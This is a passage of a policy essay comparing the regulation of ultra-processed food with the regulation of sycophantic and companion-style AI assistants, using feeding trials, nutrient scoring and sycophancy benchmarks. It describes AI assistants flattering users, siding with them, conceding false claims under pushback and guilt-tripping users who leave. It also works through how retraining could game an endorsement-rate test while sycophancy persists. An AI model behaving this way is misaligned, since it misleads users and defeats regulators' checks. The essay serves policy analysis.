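The best evidence comes from a small, tightly controlled trial reported in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019). Twenty adults lived in a hospital research unit for four weeks, eating ultra-processed food for two weeks and unprocessed food for the other two, in random order. Ultra-processed foods are industrially made products built largely from refined ingredients and additives. The researchers matched the meals for calories, sugar, fat, fiber and salt, offered about twice as much food as participants needed, and told participants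 to eat as much as they liked. People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet, roughly a fifth more, and gained 0.9 kilograms in two weeks, whereas they lost the same amount on the unprocessed diet.

Participants rated both sets of meals about equally pleasant and reported similar hunger and fullness, so better taste doesn't seem to explain the extra eating, although a trial of 20 people could miss a small difference in ratings. They ate the ultra-processed meals faster, perhaps because soft food takes less chewing, and fast eaters tend to eat more before they feel full. The menus also differed despite the matching. The ultra-processed food contained so little fiber that the researchers dissolved a supplement in the drinks, and excluding drinks, it had about 85 percent more calories per gram. Hall and colleagues calculate that the ultra-processed food's slightly lower protein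 content could explain at most half of the extra eating, if people keep eating until they have had a certain amount of protein.

*Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* points out that Hall's team set out to compare diets, not to identify a mechanism. The mechanism matters to anyone deciding what to restrict. In December 2025, San Francisco sued several food companies for marketing addictive, "hyper-palatable" products. Ludwig (2026) responds in *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?* that policy should focus instead on how food affects metabolism. A regulator of assistants could make a similar mistake by restricting warmth. In the *Science* experiments on sycophancy, a human-like style made no detectable difference to people's judgment, whereas taking their side did.

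Later trials mostly show effects in the same direction as Hall's, but smaller. Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, gave 55 overweight adults in England eight weeks each of minimally processed and ultra-processed food, with both diets following official healthy-eating advice. People lost about 2 percent of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1 percent on the ultra-processed diet, and their sense of control over cravings improved by 24 and 12 points respectively. But LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, fell further on the ultra-processed diet. Ten people dropped out while eating the minimally processed food and none while eating the ultra-processed food, which suggests the minimally processed diet was harder to stick to.

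Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026) conclude in *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* that the trials do not show that highly processed food causes obesity. They think the extra eating in Hall's trial would have faded. Intake on the ultra-processed diet did drift down, but the gap was still 459 calories a day in the second week. They also describe a trial that enrolled 43 men and found no difference in calories eaten. However, in all four trials they review that compared sharply different diets, weight changed more favorably on the less processed diet.

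The case that food processing explains decades of rising obesity is weaker. Rutigliani and colleagues cite figures showing that American obesity rose from about 12 percent to almost 35 percent between 1980 and 2016, while the share of highly processed food in Americans' diets barely changed. Larger portions might explain part of the rise. Food design probably does make people eat more over a few weeks, which is enough to justify looking at product design elsewhere, but it doesn't establish that redesigning a product will reverse a social trend.

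### The dispute over addiction

*From Tobacco to Ultraprocessed Food* (Gearhardt, Brownell and Brandt, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that many ultra-processed foods have more in common with cigarettes than with fruit. The paper is a conceptual comparison, not a systematic review, and it begins with dose. Most cigarettes contain 1 to 2 percent nicotine, enough to reward smokers but not enough to make them sick. Food makers similarly combine refined carbohydrates and fat in proportions that rarely occur in nature, but stop before the product becomes greasy or cloying.

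A reward that reaches the brain quickly is also more likely to become addictive, and processing strips out the fiber and water that slow digestion. The pleasure fades quickly as well. Gearhardt and colleagues quote a professional flavor designer telling a television interviewer that she wanted "a finish that doesn't linger too much", so that people would want more.

Assistants show something like the dose effect. In the steering-vector trial, attachment peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking and fell at higher levels. The comparison is looser for speed. An assistant answers within seconds at any hour, while a friend may be asleep, but nobody has shown that slower replies would make people less dependent.

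Critics of the paper objected that there is little good evidence of withdrawal (feeling ill when one stops) or tolerance (needing more for the same effect) with food. *Beyond False Dichotomies in Ultra‐Processed Food Policy* (2026), the three authors' reply, argues that addiction requires neither, and that there is some evidence of both with food. It says that experts classed cocaine and nicotine as merely "habituating" for decades because the drugs didn't fit a pattern derived from opioids, and that the field then moved to criteria such as craving, impaired control and continued use despite harm. In the podcast episode *Food engineering is fueling preventable disease* (2026), which Brownell hosts, Gearhardt says that people in her research don't get addicted to bananas, broccoli or salmon fillets.

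*Ultraprocessed Foods and Obesity Risk* raises a different doubt, about whether companies add salt, sugar and fat to drive consumption or because customers already want them. People who eat less salt come to prefer less salty food, so taste is partly learned. But people also learn their tastes from the industry's products, so customer demand doesn't clear the industry of responsibility. Gearhardt has consulted for law firms on ultra-processed food, and a group with a grant from Bloomberg Philanthropies funded the work. Neither fact makes the argument wrong, but both are relevant to regulators assessing it.

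*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, rejects the word "addiction" for chatbots. It argues that alcohol and tobacco products harm children regardless of brand because they all contain the same dangerous compounds, whereas chatbots differ from one another. But the design of a product can matter as much as its contents. Gearhardt and colleagues note that a nicotine patch often contains more nicotine than a cigarette but is hardly addictive, because it delivers the drug slowly and without the ritual of smoking.

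ITIF's claim that research has not established chatbot addiction is better supported. Criteria based on craving and loss of control don't require a chemical, so they could in principle cover chatbots as well as food. But the studies so far measured attachment, stated intentions and time spent, and average scores for dependence were low. Legislators gain little by putting "addictive" into a statute, because every enforcement case would then depend on a medical dispute that food researchers haven't settled after years of trying. They could avoid that dispute with a rule against making users feel guilty for leaving.

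### What the two products have in common

Food companies and chatbot developers both use people's immediate reactions to refine their products. *Social Snacks*, an essay based on interviews by the research institute Data & Society, quotes a ChatGPT user named Ariel, who said junk food "can be manufactured to make you want it more" and thought ChatGPT could be too. Another user, Trevor, called the companion he had made on ChatGPT a "diet girlfriend". These remarks show that the analogy occurs to users without a regulator suggesting it, but two people's remarks aren't evidence of how the product works.

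ITIF draws the opposite conclusion from people's preferences, arguing that because users like sycophantic answers, removing them would take away much of what people come for. Hall's trial gives good reason to distrust that inference. People ate a fifth more of meals they didn't rate as more pleasant, and felt no fuller, so asking how they liked the food wouldn't have revealed the overeating. Similarly, in the month-long trial of relationship-seeking, some people wanted the AI more while liking it less. High satisfaction scores therefore can't show that an assistant is harmless, though they do show that a cruder ban would take away something users value.

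Food is also a necessity that comes in better and worse versions, which makes it a better model than tobacco in this respect. Governments can aim to nearly eliminate cigarettes, but not food. Gearhardt and colleagues argue that this difference makes action on food more urgent, because people can't opt out of eating. Assistants aren't necessary for survival, but many people now use them at work, and the same product that flatters someone about a quarrel may also help them with a tax form. This favors changing the product over getting people to stop using it.

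Harm in both cases would add up from many small occasions. Hall's participants ate about 140 extra calories at breakfast, 250 at lunch and 110 at dinner, amounts that few people would notice. One sympathetic reply about a colleague is just as easy to overlook. ITIF cites Anthropic research that found sycophancy in 9 percent of its chatbot's answers. At that rate, someone who asks ten questions a day would get about one sycophantic answer daily.

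The effects of assistants are less certain to accumulate than those of food. Surplus calories accumulate as fat, which a bathroom scale can measure. The effects of flattery may also accumulate, or people may learn to discount praise from an assistant that praises everything. The best evidence of accumulation so far is that a month of relationship-seeking conversations increased people's interest in AI companionship, while a single conversation did not.

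Gearhardt and colleagues also describe "health washing", reformulating a product so that it seems safer while keeping what makes people overuse it. Smokers who switched to "light" cigarettes often took deeper puffs, and low-fat snacks can still be full of sugar. Similarly, a company could remove an assistant's gushing compliments, which are easy to spot, but keep its habit of accepting the user's side of the story. A rule that counts compliments would reward the company for this change. Newer models may already have changed in this way, since overt praise has fallen faster than agreement with users in personal conflicts.

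### Where the products differ

Sugar is easier to regulate than sycophancy because a laboratory can measure it, whereas assistants have no agreed harmful ingredient. Policies that need a threshold, such as a tax that rises with sugar content or a legal maximum for salt, would therefore work less well for assistants. ITIF objects to state bills that would ban "excessively sycophantic" responses because a response that one user finds polite may seem like flattery to another.

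Ultra-processed food is the closer comparison, and its definition is also in dispute. Rutigliani and colleagues describe a study that applied four definitions of highly processed food to the same 7,447 people and divided them into fifths by consumption. NOVA, the most common definition, put fewer than a third of people in the same fifth as each of the other definitions. Body weight was associated with processed food consumption under NOVA but not under the other three. The lack of an ingredient strengthens the case for testing what a product does, for example by giving an assistant a fixed set of personal conflicts and counting how often it sides with the user.

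Every can of a given cola contains the same amount of sugar, but an assistant's answer depends on the user, the wording and what it remembers from earlier conversations. This variation weakens labels, because a label that describes the average answer could mislead the person who gets the worst ones. It also weakens enforcement based on single screenshots, which may be unrepresentative. Standards based on large samples are more reliable, provided the tests include long conversations and users with different histories. ITIF would rather let parents adjust or switch off sycophantic language. That makes some sense for a product that varies by user, but it leaves out adults, and children whose parents never open the settings.

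Price also works differently for assistants than for food. *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods* reports that ultra-processed food cost roughly $0.40 to $0.60 per 100 calories in the United States between 2004 and 2016, compared with $1 to $1.40 for unprocessed food. A tax can narrow that gap, and it makes each extra can of soda cost more. Trevor paid about $20 a month for ChatGPT however long he talked to his companion, and users of the free version pay nothing. A sales tax on subscriptions might lead some people to cancel, but those who stayed would have no reason to write less. Of all the instruments, ordinary consumer taxes lose the most effectiveness when applied to assistants instead of food. Charging the company according to how its model behaves could still work if someone could measure that behavior reliably.

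A food company that changes a recipe has to change its production and packaging, whereas an AI company can replace a model overnight. The Consumer Federation of America's *Food Industry Excess Offers a Warning on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the term "twiddling" for the constant adjustment of a digital product to raise profits. Its example is Instacart, a grocery delivery app that charged some customers up to 23 percent more than others for identical items. The article is mostly about food companies using AI and barely discusses chatbots, so it isn't evidence that they do harm. Its warning about incentives still applies, because a company that can adjust its product every day can find the most profitable version faster than a snack maker can.

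Because AI models change rapidly, approval before launch is less useful, since a certificate may describe a model that no longer exists. There is more reason to test continuously and to give regulators the power to order a product withdrawn. AI products are also easy to correct. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days, but a cereal company could not do the same with boxes already in people's kitchens.

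In the United States, an assistant's answers may also have a legal protection that food does not. ITIF considers government rules on harmful content likely to violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and expects lawsuits against limits on chatting time. ITIF opposes these rules, and its view is a prediction rather than a court ruling. The legal risk is greatest for rules about which opinions an assistant may express, and probably smaller for rules about product features, such as Colorado HB 1263's ban on giving out points or rewards at unpredictable intervals to encourage engagement. Even ITIF supports mandatory labels on paid content, so requiring disclosure of advertising looks like the safest place to start.

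Finally, research on assistants is much younger than research on food, though its randomized trials compare well. The main ones lasted about a month and enrolled hundreds or thousands of people, while feeding trials of ultra-processed food have had roughly 10 to 55 participants and lasted from two days to eight weeks, according to *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*. But food research also has decades of follow-up on serious outcomes. *Ultra-Processed Food Addiction* describes four studies that tracked people for 7 to 19 years on average and found death rates 25 to 62 percent higher among those who ate the most ultra-processed food. These studies can't rule out that other differences between heavy and light eaters explain the result, but nothing comparable exists for assistants. Thin long-term evidence weakens the case for measures that are hard to reverse, and strengthens the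 case for making companies share data and for rules that expire unless legislators renew them.

### Treating companions like drugs

Some advocates want governments to regulate companion chatbots the way they regulate medicines. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) takes drugs and medical devices as its precedent, because their makers must show that a product is safe before selling it. Bernstein's Brookings policy brief, *From Bans to Recalls* (2026), proposes approval before launch as the baseline and recall as the most urgent tool. She argues that so-called bans on companion bots for minors are really recalls, because a company could bring its product back after showing it was safe.

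Two of her points carry over well whichever model one prefers. The first is that regulators should look at a product's impact instead of its maker's intent, which covers sycophancy that nobody planned. The second is that a company that acts alone to make its AI companion less engaging may lose users to rivals, so a common minimum standard protects careful companies. A food company that cuts sugar when its competitors don't faces the same problem.

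Bernstein's claim that companions actively accelerate loneliness goes further than the evidence, however, because the research she cites on heavy use shows only an association. Brookings' earlier article describes studies of companion harms as "just emerging". Approval is also slow. The same article puts the path to market at about nine years for a drug and seven for a device, and a chatbot company would replace its model many times in that period. The drug model fits best where the product is narrow and the users are vulnerable, such as companions sold to children or chatbots that offer therapy. For a general-purpose assistant, it would delay a lot of ordinary help to control a small share of conversations.

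### What people would do without the assistant

People who give up ultra-processed food eat something else, and Hall's trial measured that swap directly. It is much harder to know what an assistant replaces, and Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that whether a chatbot does harm at all can depend on this. In one of the *Science* experiments, the comparison was a non-sycophantic chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The finding that models affirm users more often than people do comes from comparing models with strangers on Reddit and advice columnists. Someone who doesn't ask ChatGPT about a fight with their sister is more likely to ask a friend, and friends may flatter even more.

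This is a serious objection to measures that work by reducing use, such as bans and time limits. Data & Society's interviewees turned to chatbots because therapy cost too much, it was the middle of the night, or they feared being judged. The essay calls these conversations "social snacks" that can't sustain anyone for long, but it also says that for many users the alternative is isolation. Taking away the chatbot doesn't give these users anyone else to talk to. A government that restricts companions for lonely adults without knowing what they will do instead could easily leave some of them worse off.

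Tappin's objection is much weaker against rules that change the product. If a law requires an assistant to stop siding with users automatically, most users will presumably keep using it, so the relevant comparison is with the same assistant without that behavior. The sycophancy and relationship-seeking trials came close to making this comparison, although a neutral assistant is a fairer benchmark than one that condemns the user.

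European law already depends on the choice of baseline. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques that lead people into significantly harmful decisions they "would not have otherwise taken". Tappin finds nothing in the Act or its guidelines that specifies the baseline. A company could argue that its users would have received equally bad advice from a friend, and a regulator would struggle to disprove it. If a rule defined the baseline as the same assistant without the disputed feature, both sides would have a comparison they could test.

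## Defining and measuring the behavior to be regulated

A government that wants to restrict advertising for unhealthy food must first decide which foods are unhealthy. "Junk food" is too vague to enforce, and a list of named products would go out of date whenever a new product launched. Most food rules therefore use a nutrient profile model, which scores a food's composition to determine whether a regulation applies to it. An AI assistant has no list of ingredients, so a regulator needs something else to score.

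### How a points score works

Health and consumer groups in Britain wanted a single scheme with a clear cut-off for deciding which foods companies should not advertise to children, according to a University of Oxford document on the UK's nutrient profiling model. The Food Standards Agency produced this scheme in 2004–05. According to the UK government's *UK nutrient profiling model*, it was first used in television advertising rules in 2007 and in rules for other media in 2017.

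A product gets "A" points for the energy, saturated fat, sugar and sodium in 100 grams, and "C" points for fruit, vegetables and nuts, fiber and protein. Its score is A minus C. A food is classed as "less healthy" if it scores 4 or more, and a drink if it scores 1 or more. The UK government's *Nutrient profiling model 2018* updates the model but keeps these cut-offs.

Ordinary Coca-Cola sold in Britain contains 10.6 grams of sugar per 100 milliliters. The model scores even drinks by weight, so this becomes about 10.2 grams per 100 grams. In the 2004–05 version, a product gets one sugar point above 4.5 grams, a second above 9 and a third above 13.5, so Coca-Cola gets two. It has too little energy and salt to earn other A points, and nothing in it earns C points. Its total score is 2, which the model classifies as "less healthy".

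If the company cut the sugar to 5 grams, the drink would still score 1 and the restrictions would still apply. At 4.5 grams it would score 0 and the restrictions would no longer apply. Cutting further would gain nothing under the rule, so companies have a reason to stop just below the cutoff. For a drink this is tolerable, because one with 4.5 grams contains less than half as much sugar as before.

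Some thresholds cause larger jumps in score. Under the UK government's *Annex C basis of the nutrient food component and scoring*, a product with 11 or more A points cannot count its protein points unless it earns the full 5 points for fruit, vegetables and nuts. For example, a cereal with 10 A points, 3 points for fiber and 4 for protein scores 3 and passes. If slightly more salt raises it to 11 A points, it loses its protein points and its score rises to 8.

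Companies respond to the score. According to *Nutrient Profiling Model*, a guide from the Food and Drink Federation, a trade body, many used the score as a benchmark for healthier recipes before recent restrictions on promotions and advertising made it more prominent. Using one score for several rules helps because companies can work toward a single target.

But a shared score is slow to change. The government consulted on an update to the score in 2018 and published it in January 2026, without yet applying it to any policy. According to the British Nutrition Foundation, the changes include counting free sugars, such as those added to food, instead of total sugars. An eight-year wait would be far too long for a test of AI models.

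### Defining food by how it is made

Ultra-processed food is harder to define because the definition depends partly on how a company made the product and why it used each ingredient. A laboratory can measure the sugar in a biscuit but often can't tell how the biscuit was made. An inspector can read the list of additives, though, and California uses additives in its definition. Its Assembly Bill 1264, signed in October 2025, broadly covers foods that contain additives such as emulsifiers, colorings or flavorings and that also either are high in saturated fat, sodium or added sugar or contain certain sweeteners. The state's health department has until June 2028 to define which of these foods are "of concern", and schools must stop serving those by 2035. In July 2025, the federal Food and Drug Administration and Department of Agriculture asked the public for evidence to help them write a uniform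 definition.

California's definition of ultra-processed food is a compromise that uses additives as a proxy for processing and then narrows the category with nutrient limits. This makes it enforceable, but a company could avoid it by removing an additive while keeping the soft texture that lets people eat quickly.

Regulators of assistants face the same choice. A rule about how a company trains its model, such as a ban on learning from thumbs-up ratings, resembles defining foods by how they are processed. Inspectors would need access to the company's records, and sycophancy could still arise from another part of training. Scoring what the finished assistant does is closer to measuring the sugar in a food, and outsiders can do it. Training records are still useful for finding out why an assistant failed.

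### Counting endorsements

The simplest candidate is the action endorsement rate, which Cheng and colleagues used to compare models with people. A researcher sends the assistant a set of personal questions. Another model, GPT-4o in their study, then labels each reply as explicitly endorsing what the user did or plans to do, explicitly not endorsing it, implicitly endorsing it, or neutral. Only the explicit replies count. If $E$ replies endorse the action and $R$ reject it, then

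$$\text{endorsement rate} = \frac{E}{E+R}$$

Cheng and colleagues left out the other replies because people could not classify them consistently, and the measure is reliable only because of this exclusion. Two trained students labeled a sample of 800. They agreed on 49 percent when choosing among all four labels (Cohen's kappa 0.31) and on 84 percent when choosing only between endorsing and rejecting (kappa 0.67). Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. On the two-way choice, GPT-4o agreed with the students at least as well as they agreed with each other.

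The human baseline of 39 percent comes from Reddit and advice columns, so it probably reflects American norms. A regulator in Japan or Brazil would need to collect its own data. Cheng and colleagues also don't present the baseline as an ideal.

It is also not entirely clear how far above this baseline the models were. The published article reports that models endorsed users' actions 48 percent more than people did on ordinary advice questions. The models' rate was about 58 percent if that is a relative difference, or 87 percent if it means percentage points.

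"49 percent more often" probably means 49 percentage points higher. The caption to the article's main chart describes each bar's label as the difference from the human baseline. For one set of questions that baseline is zero, so a relative difference can't be calculated. The gaps for the three sets are 48, 51 and 47, and their average rounds to the 49 percent in the headline.

A later result gives some reason for caution. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found an average gap of 17.8 points on the same kind of question, close to the 19 points that the relative reading implies. The match may be a coincidence, because they tested four much smaller models with a different judge and slightly changed instructions. A regulator should state its limit as an actual rate, such as 49 percent, to avoid this confusion.

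Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also show that developers can lower the rate. In their method, the model imagines the other people affected by a situation and learns to prefer replies that none of them would find unacceptable. This cut the gap from 17.8 to 8.0 points. Before training, the model they studied most closely sided with 75 percent of Reddit posters whom the forum had judged to be at fault; after training, it sided with 34 percent. When given each side of the same quarrel separately, it cleared both people 27 percent of the time, down from 63 percent. The improvement on this two-sided test suggests that training changed the behavior and not just the score. The rates remain well above zero, and the study does not show that the method works on the largest commercial models.

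### Testing longer conversations

The endorsement rate usually comes from a single reply, but real users argue back. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a model play a user who responds to the assistant over ten messages, five from each side. The 390 sycophancy scenarios include a worker who wants help justifying manipulated test data. A second model looks for the sentence that most favors the user's position and assesses what would change without it. The failure is mild if the recommendation stays the same, and serious if the sentence changes the takeaway or is the whole point of the reply.

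Eight recent models failed between 26 percent (Grok 4.6) and 64 percent (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the scenarios, and GPT-6-Astra failed 27 percent. Of the failures that the judge cited, 94 percent came after the first reply, so a single-reply test would have missed nearly all of them. The judge's labels matched human labels about as closely as human labels matched each other, and repeating the test changed the failure rates by 3 to 5 percentage points. But Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two candidates for each scenario and kept the one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed if it failed only one. This made the test harder, especially for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which is also one of the eight models tested, so the results do not show how often sycophancy occurs in daily use.

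*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested models against a simulated user who is wrong and never gives in, arguing for up to 25 turns. The table shows how often each model ended up asserting the user's false claim or stereotype as true.

| Model | False claim, by turn 5 | False claim, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
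| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false claims include a few conversations, at most 8 in 100, where the model didn't know the right answer from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 was both the judge and one of the models tested, which is a weakness, although a person who checked 100 verdicts agreed with 88 of them. Someone in a delusional spiral might argue for 25 turns, though few real users would do so about traffic lights. GPT-5.6 Terra would have had a perfect score on stereotypes if the test had been limited to five turns.

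Longer tests also show that reducing sycophancy can make an assistant respond worse to users' feelings. Pulipaka and colleagues scored separately whether the assistant acknowledged what the user was going through. When they instructed Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first, its sycophancy failures fell from 64 to 7 percent, but its failures to respond appropriately to the user's feelings rose from 5.5 to 42 percent. Instructions that asked for both honesty and warmth reduced sycophancy failures to 25 percent without making the model less warm. The researchers wrote those instructions with their own scoring rules in mind, so the benefit may be smaller on other tests. A law that judged models only on sycophancy would favor the accuracy-first version, despite its worse responses to users' feelings.

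Ordinary raters may find it hard to separate sycophancy from kindness. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) is a three-part questionnaire that works for human and automated raters. People tend to view replies favorably when they score high on one part, "excitement", but not when they score high on another, "obsequiousness". The scale also overlaps with how empathetic a reply seems, so a strict limit on the total score could penalize ordinary kindness.

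### Scoring attachment and manipulation

Kirk and colleagues measured relationship-seeking by giving 100 models the same 100 prompts and having GPT-4.1 score every reply from 1 to 10. The models date from 2023 to 2025, so the results don't cover those released in 2026. People had confirmed that a Llama model the researchers adjusted to be more or less relationship-seeking seemed more so at higher settings, but this only indirectly supports GPT-4.1's scores of commercial products. Moving the Llama model from the lowest setting to the highest also raised its score on a sycophancy test from 37 to 89 percent. Limiting one behavior might therefore also reduce the other.

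An average score can hide the cases that matter most. *INTIMA* (2025), a test of companionship behavior, found that models did less to maintain boundaries as users became more vulnerable. The same models were capable of maintaining boundaries, since they explained their limits properly when a user claimed the models were "growing" or "learning". A regulator should report results for vulnerable users separately.

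Combining faults in one score creates a different problem, because a low mark doesn't show which fault the assistant has. On its safety scale, *CompanionBench* (2026) gives the lowest mark both to replies that foster dependence and to cold refusals like "I'm just an AI". That may suit a developer who wants to avoid both, but it is less useful for enforcement.

Other benchmarks test for dark patterns, design tricks that steer people against their own interests. One listed by Georgetown Law, DarkBench, tests for several behaviors, including attempts to keep users talking. The most usable measure is perhaps De Freitas and colleagues' count of manipulative goodbyes. It clearly distinguished companion apps from one another, and a court could understand it. However, it covers only one moment in a conversation, and the results are from 2025.

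*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) describes the broadest current test. The test has 809 measures of good and bad behavior, from encouraging dependence to giving legal advice. Simulated teenagers and adults held six-turn conversations with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. Models avoided the harmful behavior in 53 percent of the conversations designed to test for it, and in 45 percent of those about psychological harms. They encouraged dependence more often with teenagers than with adults.

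The judge was GPT-5.6 Luna, another of the models tested. A majority of outside experts agreed with its verdict in 83 percent of the cases they reviewed, and when it judged the same conversations three times, it gave the same verdict every time in about the same share of them. The simulated users pushed hard, so this test's results, too, are not everyday rates. The overall score would also make a poor legal limit, because an assistant could offset fostering dependence by giving good privacy advice. Britain's food model lets fiber offset sugar in a similar way. That is defensible when both are part of the same meal, but good privacy advice does not help a teenager whose AI companion makes her feel guilty for logging off.

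### Asking the users

All of these tests score the assistant. Outcome measures instead record what happens to users, who are the ones harmed. The simplest example is separation distress, which Kirk and colleagues measured by asking users a weekly question about sadness when conversations ended, answered on a scale from 0 to 100.

One question is a weak basis for a law, but the answers did correspond to behavior. Participants who chose to say goodbye to the AI at the end of the study scored 66 on average, compared with 36 for the others. This shows that the question measures something real, but not that the sadness is harmful, since people may be sad to lose a useful tool.

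Outcomes take a long time to measure. The month-long trial used a single research model, so it provides no comparable scores for today's commercial assistants. Regulators could sensibly use outcome studies every few years to find out which behaviors do harm, and quick tests of those behaviors to check each new model. Food regulators already work this way. They score a brand of crisps on its salt and saturated fat, relying on earlier research into their effects rather than waiting to see whether that brand causes heart attacks.

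### Passing the test while staying sycophantic

Suppose a regulator adopts the endorsement rate and sets the limit at 49 percent, ten points above the human baseline. It sends 1,000 personal questions to an assistant. In its first replies, the assistant explicitly endorses the user's action 400 times, explicitly rejects it 100 times, and does neither 500 times. The rate counts only the 500 explicit endorsements and rejections, so it is 400 out of 500, or 80 percent, and the assistant fails.

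The provider retrains the assistant to help without comment. When a user wants to ignore a friend's calls out of spite, the new version just drafts an excuse instead of praising her for setting a boundary, as the old one did. Of the 400 endorsements, 310 become replies of this kind, which the formula excludes. That leaves 90 endorsements and 100 rejections, an endorsement rate of 47 percent. The assistant passes, although it rejects no more plans than before.

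Now suppose the 100 users whose plans the assistant rejected argue back, and by the fifth reply it endorses 60 of those plans. It now endorses 150 actions and rejects 40, an endorsement rate of 79 percent. The conversation has undone almost all of the apparent improvement, but the regulator's test misses this because it stops at the first reply. Training against a test of first replies could produce this result even if the provider didn't plan it.

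The comparison with Coca-Cola fails here because a drink that meets the sugar limit contains less sugar, whereas this assistant has mostly changed the form of its sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues warn that training a model against their judge would teach it to satisfy the judge's interpretation of the rules. They released their test for evaluation only, but developers will optimize for any test that has legal consequences.

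A regulator can make the test harder to game by scoring the assistant's final position after the user has pushed back, and by keeping some questions secret and replacing them regularly. It should test the consumer app as well as the developer interface, since Klem and Peters found that the same model can behave quite differently in the two. It could also report explicit endorsements as a share of all replies, to reveal any sudden rise in neutral replies. Counting implicit endorsements would do more to close the loophole, but human judges agree least about those replies, and companies would contest the results.

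The limit also needs to allow for chance. With only 190 explicit replies, a measured rate of 47 percent has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the imaginary assistant's pass could be luck. With 2,000 explicit replies, the margin shrinks to about 2 points. The regulator must fix the number of questions, the judge model and its exact instructions in advance. Otherwise a company could rerun the test until it passed. Britain's food guidance is similarly specific, requiring even an oat drink sold by volume to be scored by weight.

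An upper limit alone on how often an assistant endorses users' plans would let it pass by criticizing every plan. People endorse many of the plans they hear about because many plans are fine. For ordinary questions, the target should therefore be a range around the rate at which people endorse plans, with a much lower ceiling for questions about clearly harmful plans.

### Which assistants a rule should cover

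A rule limited to companion apps would be easier to write and would affect fewer companies, but it would miss most of the activity that worries people. In the British survey by Kirk and colleagues, people who used AI for companionship mostly turned to general-purpose assistants. A company could also avoid the rule by calling its companion a wellness coach.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI companion as any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. This definition matches how people use these products and works well for research. It is hard to apply as a legal category, because the same assistant is a companion to one user and a spreadsheet helper to another, and its maker can't know beforehand which it will be.

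The better approach is to apply the same behavioral test to every widely used assistant that will hold a personal conversation. Britain's nutrient profiling model similarly scores yogurt and pizza with the same formula instead of asking whether either is junk food, and only drinks have a different cut-off. A bank's customer-service bot could qualify for an exemption by showing that it declines to answer the test questions. Products sold as companions, or open to children, could face stricter limits because their users are likely to be more exposed.

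Under this approach, makers of general-purpose assistants would have to pay for tests about quarrels and loneliness even if most of their customers write code. The cost seems modest, since automated tests are cheap compared with training a model, and a size threshold could exempt small companies. The KIDS Act that the European Commission proposed in September 2026 also covers both companions and general chatbots. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, points out that the Act's separate definitions have little legal significance because the same duties apply to both.

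### Why "emotional dependency" is hard to test before release

The same proposal would require providers to avoid features "likely to create emotional dependencies" in minors. To comply, a provider would have to predict how a child's relationship with the product will develop. Roeingh describes a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed her, and invites her to come back and talk. No single message is obviously harmful, and the concern is their combined effect over months. Tests like *FIGS* cover one conversation at a time, so they can't detect such a pattern.

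There is no agreed point at which attachment becomes dependence. A teenager who confides in a chatbot every evening may be getting through a bad month or withdrawing from her friends, and the chat logs could look the same in both cases. Age also matters, as Roeingh notes, since a design that does not affect a 17-year-old may affect a 10-year-old.

Even with an agreed definition, dependence would be hard to measure. Suppose that 1 percent of users become dependent on an ordinary assistant within a month and that a new feature doubles this to 2 percent. A company would need about 2,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It would have to run the study for a month and repeat it for major updates. For a law about minors, it would also have to recruit children for an experiment meant to find out whether the product harms them, which few ethics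 boards would approve.

A legislature can avoid much of this by naming behaviors instead of the condition they may lead to. Roeingh's examples include a bot that acts upset when a child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people. A company can test for all of these before release by running many long conversations with simulated users. The law could keep the term "emotional dependency" as the reason for the list and as grounds for extending it. After release, surveys of real users could show whether the law lists the right behaviors.

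## Labels, warnings and disclosures

Once a regulator can measure a behavior, its mildest option is to tell the public about it. Labels keep the product on sale and let buyers decide, so most people see them as harmless. How much good they do depends heavily on the type of label. Calorie counts on menus have barely changed what people order, but Chile's warning labels, together with other rules introduced at the same time, led companies to change thousands of recipes.

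### Calorie counts on menus

*Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review for the health research network Cochrane, pooled 16 randomized studies with 9,850 participants, mostly in restaurants, cafeterias and shops. For a meal of 600 calories, people who saw calorie labels chose 11 fewer calories, a reduction of 1.8 percent. The reviewers are confident in that figure. Eight studies that measured how much people ate found a larger reduction of 35 calories, or 5.9 percent, but the reviewers put little weight on them because most were short laboratory studies.

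Since April 2022, England has required restaurants, pubs, cafés and takeaways with at least 250 employees to show calories on their menus. Polden, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the association between the introduction of mandatory calorie labelling*, surveyed 6,578 customers leaving 330 outlets, about half before the rule and half after. They found no clear change in the number of calories people bought. After adjusting for differences between the two groups, they estimate that people bought 11 more calories per visit after the rule, with a margin of error from 27 fewer to 50 more.

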